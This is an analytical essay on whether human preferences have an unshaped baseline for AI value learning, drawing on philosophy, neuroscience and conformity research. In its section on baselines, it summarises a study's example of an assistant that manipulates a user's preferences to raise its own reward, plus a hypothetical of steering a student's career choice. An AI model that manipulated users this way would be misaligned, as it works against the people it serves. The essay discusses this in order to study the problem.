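# Whether human preferences have an unshaped baseline from which AI could learn values

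## What a baseline of preferences is and why value learning wants one

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with what people intend and value. Many alignment methods rely on value learning, in which an AI system estimates what people want or value from data about them and then acts on the estimate. Family, schooling, fashion and technology have already partly shaped what these people want. A baseline is a state of preferences used as a reference point, either for learning someone's values or for judging how her preferences later change. Critics of value learning doubt that any state of preferences is neutral enough to serve as a baseline.

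Suppose an 18-year-old wants to become a doctor. Her parents, her friends and most of the adults she respects admire doctors. She has an AI assistant that helps her choose courses, draft applications and plan the next ten years. If her ambition is evidence of her values, the assistant should help her into medical school. If it is a product of her surroundings, efficient help may do her a disservice, because she could spend a decade earning other people's admiration and find that she never cared much for the work. Asking her may not settle which it is, since the ambition could feel the same to her in both cases.

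### Several things she might be said to want

A preference is an attitude of wanting one thing more than another, whether or not it shows in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its basic form as "Agent A prefers X to Y", as in "the student prefers medicine to engineering". Economists have often identified preferences with choices, a view called revealed preference theory. Hausman (2024) rejects this view in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*. For him, a preference is a total evaluation, one that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. If the student applies only to medical schools because she wrongly believes that the engineering deadline has passed, her choice reveals very little about which subject she would rather study.

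*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a desire, which has a single object, from a preference, which compares options. A felt desire is a want as someone experiences it, before any correction or reflection, such as the pull a student feels when she pictures herself on a hospital ward. An endorsed desire is one that she wants to have and regards as her own; psychologists call it ego-syntonic. She may feel the pull towards medicine and disown it ("that's my mother talking"), just as she may disown the pull towards staying in bed. People tend to assume that endorsed desires come from somewhere deeper than urges do. Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, traces that intuition to Approval Reward, his name for a hypothesised innate brain reward for being, or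 imagining being, approved of by others.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) gives the example of a nearby fast-food restaurant, which may change what someone wants to eat now without changing her wish to be a person who eats healthily. Meta-preferences change more slowly than preferences, though something like a chronic illness can change them too. The student's meta-preference might be to want a career for the work rather than the praise. Franklin and colleagues add that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. The student might be glad if a summer job in a hospital had led her to want a career in medicine, but resent it if a targeted advertising campaign had, even though she would want the same career either way.

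Finally, idealised values are what she would want under improved conditions. Franklin and colleagues list the usual conditions as rational reflection, full information, enough time to ponder and no pressure. They also point out that this list is itself a set of meta-preferences, since someone could reasonably hold that her true wants appear in the heat of the moment and that cool reflection dulls them. To apply the "no pressure" condition, we would have to work out what the student would want without her admiring circle's influence, which is already something like a baseline.

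### How value learning works

An AI system can learn values from people's choices, statements or ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning uses choices. The system observes what a person does and looks for a reward function, a rule assigning numbers to states and actions, under which the behaviour makes sense. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a prominent method for language models, uses ratings. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

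In either case the system needs a theory of how wants produce behaviour, and the theory has to allow for slips. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is the Boltzmann model:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability of a choice c rises with the exponential of its expected utility E[U(c)], and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose medicine is worth one unit more to the student than engineering. With β = 1 she picks medicine about 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%. A value learner runs the formula backwards to infer, from a record of choices, the utilities that would make those choices likely. The formula doesn't represent how the utilities came about, so a gap created by her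 parents' admiration counts as much as one she would have had in any environment.

Some recent work breaks the learning target into separate values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each value a label and a function that scores every option by how far it promotes that value. For a traveller, the efficiency score could be the trip's duration as a negative number, so that shorter trips score higher. An assistant built this way might give the student one function for helping people and another for social standing, and might infer that she ranks medicine first because of social standing. It would still have to decide whether her concern for standing is hers in any sense that matters.

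Once the system has an estimate of her preferences, it can optimise for them directly, which here means getting her into medical school. Alternatively, it can aim at what she would prefer if she knew more or had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies this kind of extrapolation to humanity as a whole.

### How loosely alignment papers use the words

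The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets for alignment. Most of the technical literature is less careful about these distinctions. The best evidence is an audit by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started with four heavily cited papers, most of them on learning from human feedback, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citation count and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two co-authors then read each paper against a rubric of 13 questions.

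By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Of the papers, 82% use preferences to stand in for values, and 9% start from principles. Some 53% treat values as static, and 91% do not specify whose values the system should follow.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on preferences against principles. On whether a paper defines value, they agreed 75.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (kappa corrects for chance agreement; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). On static against dynamic, agreement was 51% and kappa was 0.13, which is very weak. The rubric also counted a paper as "static" if it merely failed to explain how values change, so the 53% includes papers that took no position. The search also started from papers on human feedback, so it was bound to find a lot of preference data. Still,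 a split of 82 to 9 is too wide for these problems to explain. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, likewise ends by suggesting a more precise definition of value alignment.

Much of the data can be called "preferences" only loosely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether an output is helpful, harmless or truthful by criteria they have been given. That is different from saying what they want for themselves.

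All this looseness makes the student's problem hard to see. If her values are just the preferences she shows now, her wish to be a doctor is data about her values and there is nothing more to ask. A baseline is of interest only if we accept that a present preference can misrepresent a person's values.

### What a baseline would do

One use of a baseline would be to supply the input to idealisation, since information and reflection have to work on existing wants. If the student learns about night shifts, debt and the satisfactions of treating patients, she will weigh them against what she cares about now, including being admired. If her current wants contain an influence she would reject, the extrapolation starts from that influence too. A baseline would give it a starting point with fewer such influences.

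A baseline's other purpose is to make manipulation detectable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training has rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. This is a success by the measure used to train the assistant, and the final Alice agrees, but the initial Alice might be horrified. Carroll and colleagues observe that calling the change an influence at all requires answering the question "relative to what?" They choose as their reference the way the person's preferences would have evolved without the system.

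The same could happen to the student. Suppose engineering students are easier for her assistant to please, so it steers her toward engineering, and at 25 she is a contented engineer. Whether the assistant manipulated her or she just grew up depends on what we compare her with.

Detecting the assistant's influence and providing the input to idealisation require different things of a baseline. A record of what she wanted the day before she installed the assistant might be good enough to detect its influence, even though her parents had already shaped what she wanted. If the same record were used as the input to idealisation, that parental influence would be part of the input too.

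### Three senses of "unshaped"

On the strictest reading, an unshaped preference is one that nothing outside the person has caused, and no such preference exists. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects findings from psychology, economics and sociology on how preferences form through contact with tools, media, institutions and other people. Even measuring preferences affects them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. A careers adviser who asks the student what she wants therefore slightly influences her answer. But if critics of baselines mean only that every preference has outside causes, their point is true but rather weak, because every belief has outside causes too, including the correct ones.

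On a more modest reading, baseline preferences are those free of social shaping, which is the causal influence of other people, institutions and media on what someone wants. (If she only says "medicine" at dinner to keep the peace, her circle has shaped what she says and perhaps nothing else.) Thirst might pass this test, but the wish to be a doctor hardly can, since medicine is a social institution and she learned from others that it exists. Her age makes the test harder to pass, because adolescents are more sensitive to peers and social approval, according to research that Kanwal and Tran cite.

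The least demanding reading requires only that the AI has not affected the preference. If she formed her want before she used the assistant, it may well qualify with respect to that assistant. Whether it is free of influence from AI in general is more doubtful, because a recommendation algorithm may have been showing her surgeons since she was twelve.

Arguments about baselines go wrong when they switch between these readings. Showing that all her wants are socially shaped wouldn't settle whether AI had influenced all of them, and a want that predates every AI system may still have come from her father.

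### The tests and the candidates

Each candidate baseline has to pass three tests. The state must exist (existence), it must be possible to find out what it contains (knowability), and there must be a reason for it to count more than the same person's other states (authority).

Suppose the student would have wanted to be a marine biologist if she had grown up in a fishing town where nobody thought much about doctors. There may be a fact of this kind, but it would be very hard to establish, because there is only one of her and she grew up where she did. Even if someone established it, the fishing town would have shaped that wish too, so it is unclear why it should outrank her wish to be a doctor.

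Authority is the easiest test to skip, because "unshaped" already sounds like praise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some social influence is part of what a value is, as in a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's commitment to a norm of equality, so removing the influence would remove the value too. They also argue that other social influence is oppressive and leaves people with preferences that seem contrary to their own interests. An assistant therefore can't decide how to treat a preference just from knowing that other people influenced it.

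Five candidates for this baseline recur in the debate. Two are preferences that other people have not influenced, or have not pushed on the person. The other three are states that AI, or a stage in its training, has not yet changed.

- Innate drives: what biology makes a person want, before upbringing adds to it.
- The person free of social pressure: what she would want if nobody's approval, or power over her options, weighed on her.
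- Preferences as they would have developed without the AI: the course her wants would have taken if the assistant had done nothing.
- Records from before AI: the writings, survey answers and choices that people left behind before AI systems could influence them.
- The language model before human feedback: a base model, which has learned to predict human text and which no rater has yet corrected.

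## The argument that felt desires are already socially shaped

The usual input to value learning is whatever people want now, and critics complain that a good deal of it came from other people. Their complaint comes down to a short argument:

1. Value learning reads people's felt desires or endorsed desires.
2. Social influence produces most of these desires.
3. A desire that social influence has produced is not an unshaped starting point.
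4. So the usual input to value learning is not a baseline.

The claim about what value learning measures is roughly correct, although ratings also reflect the guidelines that raters follow. Kanwal and Tran make a fair point that many AI researchers assume preferences already exist inside a person and choices merely reveal them.

The word "or" is a bigger problem, because a student's felt pull toward medicine and her considered endorsement of it may have different causes. Evidence that other people produced one doesn't automatically show that they produced the other. The most detailed account in the alignment debate of how approval shapes desires treats the two very differently.

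### How approval could create a desire

That account is Steven Byrnes's hypothesis of Approval Reward, which he set out in a series of posts in late 2025. He models the brain as a reinforcement learner. Certain circuits send out positive or negative reward signals, and the person learns to want whatever tends to happen just before the positive ones. *Social drives 1* (2025) defines a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and so now seems good as an end in itself. If the concept stops predicting reward, the person unlearns the desire.

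Suppose a student tells her aunt, a surgeon she admires, that she is thinking about medical school, and the aunt is delighted. Byrnes proposes that when the two are paying attention to each other like this, a circuit in the student's hypothalamus and brainstem responds to her aunt's pleasure with a reward. (He thinks the same circuit makes a friend's happiness pleasant even when the friend isn't thinking about us, which he calls Sympathy Reward.) Because the student was thinking about medicine when the reward arrived, medicine now seems a little better to her.

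Byrnes uses the example of a spider to extend the argument from real approval to imagined approval. A genome can build a brain that detects a big spider in plain view, but it can't build a direct detector for a spider that someone has good reason to think is under the bed. If only the sight of a spider triggered a penalty, people would soon learn to avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. Byrnes's answer is that the brain generalises before it sends the signal, so thinking about a hidden spider is similar enough to seeing one to trigger a real penalty. Approval works the same way, so the student revising chemistry alone can imagine her aunt's approval and get a real, though weaker, reward.

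Byrnes uses this to explain pride, and why people follow norms when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* he guesses that approval triggers reward signals thousands of times a day in most people. He contrasts people with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the owner notices it following the rules. Byrnes expects this to produce something like a desire to be noticed following the rules, but no pride. The robot's reward depends on what its owner sees, whereas a person's reward depends partly on their own thoughts.

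Since thoughts can trigger the reward, thoughts about one's own desires can too, even though nobody else can observe them. When the student thinks of herself as someone who wants to heal people, she imagines an audience that would be impressed, so it feels good to be that kind of person. Wanting to spend the year on the sofa gives her no such feeling. Byrnes concludes that the desires we endorse are mostly, though not always, those that would impress our "friends and idols", his shorthand for people we like and people who seem important to us. Urges, such as wanting sweets, come mainly from the rest of the reward system.

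If Byrnes is right, the claim that social influence produces most desires does well for endorsed desires and rather badly for urges. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to improve value learning by ignoring urges and keeping only what people endorse, because that filter would keep the more socially shaped part. (Whether long reflection would undo the effect is a separate question.)

Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who plans to be a doctor in 15 years and takes a chemistry class now as the first step. She has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned to want it from the rewards of practising medicine. Something has to motivate her today, and Byrnes claims that this is "almost always" an immediate signal from Approval Reward. He says the same about someone who saves for three months to buy a car. Saving is partly unpleasant, but the saver feels proud straight away and probably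 tells friends about the plan, or imagines telling them.

The argument gives good reason to think that something must reward the student now, but weaker reason to think that the reward comes from approval. Picturing a patient recovering could also reward her now, through the Sympathy Reward in Byrnes's own theory. Her desire would then be about other people, but they wouldn't have instilled it. Byrnes bases his "almost always" on his reading of everyday life and offers no measurements.

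The whole mechanism is a hypothesis. Byrnes describes the neuron groups involved as hypothesised and says the details of how Approval Reward works in humans remain open. There is little doubt that people care about approval, but it is speculative to claim that one innate circuit, working through imagined audiences, accounts for most of what they endorse.

### Objections, and people in whom the drive seems weak

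One reader of Byrnes's post doubted that the concept of Approval Reward has clear limits. If it explains saving for a car, it can explain a very wide range of human actions, and the reader couldn't see what it predicts that a rival account would not. Byrnes left this to other commenters. One replied that psychologists already take social reward for granted, so the open question is how strongly and how often it moves people. Another thought unclear limits were acceptable at an early stage, and predicted that people will wrongly expect non-human things, such as wild animals they try to befriend, to seek approval. But a general habit of seeing human traits in animals would lead to the same mistake, so the prediction does little to distinguish Approval Reward from its rivals.

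The worry is stronger for people who defy the norms around them. Byrnes thinks they are almost certainly following norms from somewhere else, perhaps from film characters they admire. If both conformity and defiance are signs of approval at work, little could count against the theory. Another commenter, formerly "pathologically selfless", described deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a chosen fictional type, and then beginning to feel pride in acts with a selfish benefit. This is one anecdote, but if it is accurate, the audience people imagine can become very different from the people around them, and it is odd to describe an influence they chose themselves as social shaping.

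A reader angered by the post raised a different objection, pointing out that people are curious for the sake of it, enjoy beautiful things, like being good at something, and grow attached to particular people and places in ways that don't reduce to approval. Another reader mentioned ageing parents who had taken up exercise only partly for their child's approval. Byrnes agreed with this second reader, replying that he counts Approval Reward as one of many dozens of innate drives. A hungry person may carry out an hour-long plan to buy food while feeling embarrassed about it, in which case approval is working against the plan.

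This weakens the argument about baselines more than it weakens Byrnes's position. The claim about "most desires" now depends on proportions that nobody has measured. A student may love dissecting things without anyone having taught her to love it, even though a teacher had to put the first frog in front of her. In that case, other people determined what she encountered but not whether she liked it, and it isn't obvious how much of her desire is socially shaped.

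People who lack the drive would be the natural test. Byrnes believes that Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward are both very weak in sociopaths, who he estimates make up about 1% of people. If so, sociopaths should show much less of a split than usual between what they want and what they want to want. When asked in the comments how to model sociopaths' reflective desires, Byrnes first said he didn't know. In May 2026 he added that the matter made sense in his model after all, and connected it with the fact that at least some sociopaths apparently lack a firm sense of who they are. He found this fit afterwards, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. Sociopaths are also an imperfect test because Byrnes traces sociopathy to low physiological arousal, which would weaken several social drives at once.

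He does not consider autistic people a second test case, because he thinks their social drives are often unusually strong. He takes many autistic people's dislike of eye contact as a sign of this, since a person with no social reactions would find someone's eyes no more significant than a plant.

The French theorist René Girard (1923–2015) had an older and bolder theory, that people copy their desires from others, whom he called models or mediators, rather than generating their own. A sympathetic essay in The New Atlantis (2023) gives the example of ten toddlers in a room full of toys, who converge on a fire truck once one of them shows enough interest in it. Girard thought adults do the same but explain their desires to themselves with "romantic lies", stories that leave out the model. While Byrnes's student wants what would impress her aunt, Girard's would want medicine because her aunt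 wants it, and she might copy a rival as readily as a friend. But someone has to want a thing before others can copy the desire. In the essay, the first toddler may like the truck because her father is a firefighter, which is a social cause but not a case of copying another child's desire for the toy. Girard also drew his evidence largely from novels, myths and scripture, which can illustrate copying but can't show how common it is.

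### Experiments on other people's choices

To measure how much other people's choices influence ours, researchers need to run the same situation with and without that influence. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose what to listen to, rated each song they heard from one to five stars, and could then download it.

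The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. People in the independent condition saw only the names of bands and songs, while those in the social influence condition also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters randomly split the social influence group into eight "worlds" that all began with zero downloads. Each person saw only the counts from her own world, so the experiment in effect ran the same history eight times.

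In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the independent condition. The hits also differed from world to world, and a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The songs that did best in the independent condition still rarely did badly in the worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

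The independent condition is a limited baseline. The experimenters could observe it directly, but it removed only one influence, the download counts. As Salganik and colleagues say, a song's popularity there reflects the participants' existing preferences as well as the song itself, and years of radio and friends' playlists had presumably shaped those preferences. The baseline also describes a population, so we can't infer from it which songs a particular girl in world five would have downloaded had she seen no counts.

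Approval probably didn't drive these listeners' choices, since a download count can't give approval. They may have treated the counts as a hint about quality, or simply used them to choose among 48 names. The second experiment also listed the popular songs at the top of the page, where people tend to look first. So the study supports the broad claim that other people's choices affect ours, but it provides little evidence about Byrnes's mechanism.

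False information about other people's choices can have a similar effect. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers inverted the true popularity of songs, so that weak songs appeared to be hits. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

### Saying it and wanting it

A person who goes along with the crowd may not have changed her mind. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described one version of this, which he called "preference falsification", where people misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure. A citizen may applaud a government in public and stop once enough others do, while privately despising it the whole time.

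Preference falsification is the easier problem for value learning because the person still has a hidden preference, which a secret ballot or a trusted interviewer might reveal. If a circle of people who admire doctors has really changed what the student wants, she will sincerely answer "medicine" even in a confidential interview. Kuran also argued that falsification can eventually change private preferences, because when everyone hides an opinion, people stop hearing the case for it.

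Brain imaging offers one way to test whether social influence changes what people value or only what they report. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, asked people to rate the attractiveness of faces, showed them ratings supposedly given by their peers, and scanned them while they rated the faces again. The second ratings moved toward the peers'. Activity also changed in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, regions that researchers associate with how much someone values a thing. This is some evidence that people came to value the faces differently, since someone who only wanted to look agreeable could have changed their ratings without that change in brain activity.

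The review *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes a similar pattern that Nook and Zaki found with food. Participants rated how much they wanted to eat various foods, saw their peers' ratings, and then rated the foods again. Their new ratings moved toward their peers'. The ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, was more active when participants agreed with their peers than when they disagreed, and people with a stronger response conformed more.

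Agreement may feel good in itself, or it may make the food more appealing. The experiment in *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* was a direct attempt to separate these possibilities. Its 28 subjects each listed 20 songs that they wanted but didn't own, and read descriptions of two "expert" music reviewers. The researchers then varied the reviewers' opinions independently of whether the subject received a song, and report brain signals that track changes in an object's value caused by others' opinions. Byrnes would expect agreement to be rewarding, but it would also be rewarding to people who had simply learned that it tends to bring benefits, so the scans don't establish an innate circuit.

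How long such changes last matters more for value learning than where in the brain they happen. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014) measured this in *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days*. Their participants rated faces, learned a group's ratings, and rated the same faces again one day, three days, seven days or three months later. Their ratings were still shifted toward the group's after three days, but not after seven. The participants' private judgments probably did change for a few days, since politeness alone would be unlikely to last that long with nobody checking.

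People do seem to have an earlier preference to return to after a nudge this small, but upbringing is different. These participants saw a stranger's face and a single number from a group they had no ties to, whereas the student has heard about medicine for 18 years from people she loves. The three-day result doesn't suggest that she would return to some earlier ambition if her family stopped talking about medicine for a week.

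### Preferences made up on the spot

Preference falsification requires a settled private preference, and a conformity experiment needs a first rating for people to move away from. Research on constructed preferences, a field that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic helped to found, casts doubt on both. On this view, people asked what they prefer often assemble an answer on the spot from the wording, the alternatives on offer and other cues, rather than looking up a stored ranking.

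In one study, people judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw the candidates separately thought better of the first, presumably because a number of jobs is hard to judge on its own. People who saw them side by side preferred the second. It's not clear that either group was hiding its real preference, or that people had a real preference before they were asked.

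Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) gave the best-known demonstration with money in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then the most she would pay. A random device could turn either answer into an actual purchase. Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, so they had an order of preference even though an arbitrary number influenced how much they would pay.

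Ariely and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people have a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine. If the first price she sees is $25, she has to decide somehow. If she says yes, her later answers have to be consistent with that, so she must value a better wine at more than $25. From then on her choices look orderly, as if she had known from the start what the wine was worth to her.

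They found the same pattern with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price for people to remember. The 132 participants heard a 30-second sample. The experimenters then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. When participants afterwards named their own price for further bursts, the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40.

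Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, later tried to repeat these results and found only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect than the original. The threefold gap for the keyboard is therefore a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. Many other studies, though, support the more general finding that answers depend on how someone asks.

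None of this supports the claim that other people produce our desires, since a social security number isn't a social influence. But it raises a different difficulty. If the student had no settled view about medicine and dentistry until a careers form made her rank them, then the question of what she preferred before anyone influenced her has no answer. She would have no baseline at that level of detail, although she might have a coarser one ("something scientific, not sales"). Ranking the two can also change her later preferences, because people often come to value an option more because they chose it. Kanwal and Tran cite research that this happens mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as an 18-year-old's preference between two careers may well be.

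### From shaped desires to no baseline

The remaining premise, that a socially produced desire is not an unshaped starting point, holds if "unshaped" means free of social shaping, but not if it only means untouched by AI. Even a socially shaped state can serve as a reference point. In the music market, the listeners' tastes were already social, but the independent condition still made it possible to measure the effect of download counts. So the argument shows at most that the usual input isn't a socially unshaped baseline, which doesn't rule out every reference point.

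Even if social influence produced most of what the student wants, it could have worked on something that was already there. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people across cultures differ in their particular preferences but organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Perhaps a culture supplies the specific ambition, such as medicine or the priesthood, and the person supplies the more general concern it serves. Or cultures may converge on the same values because they all face the same problems, in which case the shared values are socially shaped too. If something underneath the student's ambition didn't come from other people, it is most likely to be among the drives she was born with, such as hunger.

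## Innate drives as a baseline

Innate drives, such as hunger and thirst, are what a person is disposed to want before she has learned anything from other people. Such drives surely exist, but it is less clear that they amount to preferences an AI could use, because a list of what an 18-year-old finds rewarding by nature may not settle whether she would rather be a doctor or an engineer.

### Steering and learning

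Approval Reward is part of a larger theory, described in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, in which Byrnes tries to explain how inborn drives give rise to everything an adult wants. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem (mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum) and a steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). The learning subsystem starts out rather like an untrained neural network and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem changes little during life. It follows rules set by evolution and sends the rewards and other signals that the learning subsystem learns from. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems differ, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

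The steering subsystem has some senses of its own. A region called the superior colliculus detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is. But the steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, so it is unclear how it could produce shame when someone blunders in front of a scientist she admires. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when someone tickles her because tickling combines mild signs of danger with basic safety. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict her laughter will come to rely on whatever concepts tend to accompany it, and twenty years later a dry remark in a tense meeting can make her laugh. The innate rule hasn't changed, but it now responds to things that didn't exist when it evolved.

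The essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits a steering subsystem full of special-purpose rules, but also any other theory in which these regions do many different jobs. The essay treats Byrnes's theory sympathetically but says its details are far from validated.

### What genes can't point to

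Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, reached a similar view by asking what genes could do. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he imagines an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. She can expect the AI to learn the concept of a tree, but she can't know before training which parts of the network will encode it, so she can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards it. The same problem applies to genes, because they are in place before the brain has learned anything, and the concept of death probably won't form in a predictable place. Turner infers that genes can't directly build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, her family, or someone of higher status.

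Turner makes an exception for the senses. The nerve cells that leave the retina are in predictable places, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to them and connect it to reward. He also considers whether learned concepts might settle in predictable places relative to one another. For example, the concept of a person might always form near the shape detectors. But people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, and a circuit that checked the usual location would miss their concept of a person. If they care about other people anyway, that circuit can't be what makes people care. His estimate of the chance that genes do reach several such mental events has ranged from 3% to 8% as he revised it in response to others' arguments.

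Commenters on his post thought he had underrated indirect routes. One described "proxy matching", in which a crude innate detector only has to pick out roughly the right thing at the right age, after which learning takes over. In imprinting, for example, a duckling follows the first suitable moving object it meets, which is usually its mother but occasionally a human researcher. Another commenter pointed out that elaborate systems for regulating the body evolved long before the cortex, so genes could attach goals to internal signals such as hunger without needing to find the concept of food.

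These are good objections to the idea that genes can do little with motivation. They do less to rescue innate drives as a baseline, because even in these cases the environment supplies the object. Nothing in the duckling's genes picks out its particular mother. We can write the general point as

V = L(R, E)

where V stands for a person's adult values, L for the way she learns, R for her innate reward system and E for her experience. Genes account for most of R and L. To get preferences out of R, however, we have to put in some E, and any E rich enough to produce an adult is an upbringing. One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of theories like Turner's, guessed at how much experience adds. He thought a description of our innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and a description of everything an adult likes millions or billions.

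Songbirds are born with a specific drive to copy song, but the song they copy comes from a tutor. The Asterisk essay describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, with dopamine neurons responding to how close each note comes to the memory. The drive for approval could work similarly in people. If the student was born with a drive to be approved of by people she admires, her family decided what would earn approval. In another family, the same drive might have made her want to be a priest or a prop forward. Her wish to be a doctor could then come from an innate drive and still be thoroughly social, and removing the social part would leave only a wish for approval.

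### Infants who may or may not prefer helpers

Some innate drives may have more content than this. A wish to see people help each other would be a much better starting point for value learning than a wish for applause, and for some years developmental psychologists seemed to have found an innate drive like it.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the babies both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Other babies, who watched the characters push an object without eyes up and down the hill, showed no such preference, which suggested that the first group was responding to the help and not to the upward movement.

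A much larger replication found no reliable preference for the helper. The ManyBabies consortium ran the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents and analysed the choices of 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. In the results as first published (a correction followed in 2025), 49.3% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In the version with an inanimate object, 55.9% chose the character that pushed the object upward, which also didn't differ reliably from chance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference is weaker than the original study suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist. The 2007 result rested on only 28 babies, so the larger study should count for far more as evidence about this particular display.

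Newer evidence comes from much younger babies. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-olds two looping videos of grey balls side by side. In one video a ball helped another up a slope, and in the other a ball pushed another down. Over two one-minute trials, the babies looked at the helping video for about 46 seconds and the hindering video for about 30, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping video. Only 6 of 18 did so when one ball was inert. A preregistered repeat with 18 more newborns gave nearly the same result, but the researchers lost access to the maternity ward before they could repeat the inert-ball version.

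Five-day-olds have had almost no chance to learn what helping is, so if the finding holds in larger samples, something about it is unlearned. But these babies only looked longer at one thing than another, and people also look longer at things they dislike, such as car crashes. It would also be odd if newborns liked helpers and eight-month-olds didn't, and the ManyBabies infants had to reach for a character, which is closer to wanting something than looking is. Together, the two studies support at most an early bias of attention. Such a bias is far from valuing kindness, though it could help a child learn to value it.

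### When children's sharing diverges

In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, House, Silk and colleagues (2013) studied 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, including foragers, herders and city dwellers. When children could help another person without giving anything up, older children helped more, and the societies hardly differed. When helping meant giving something up, sharing fell in all six societies as children approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, as the children in each came to behave more like the adults around them.

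If the youngest children show the baseline from which culture later departs, that baseline isn't very generous. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, describes an experiment in which three- and five-year-olds from seven cultural groups divided a few pieces of food with an adult. In four of the groups, the most common response was to keep everything. When the items were more valuable, children in all but one group were overwhelmingly selfish. But culture may already have shaped these children's choices, since three of the groups were less selfish than the rest, and even three-year-olds have been told to share.

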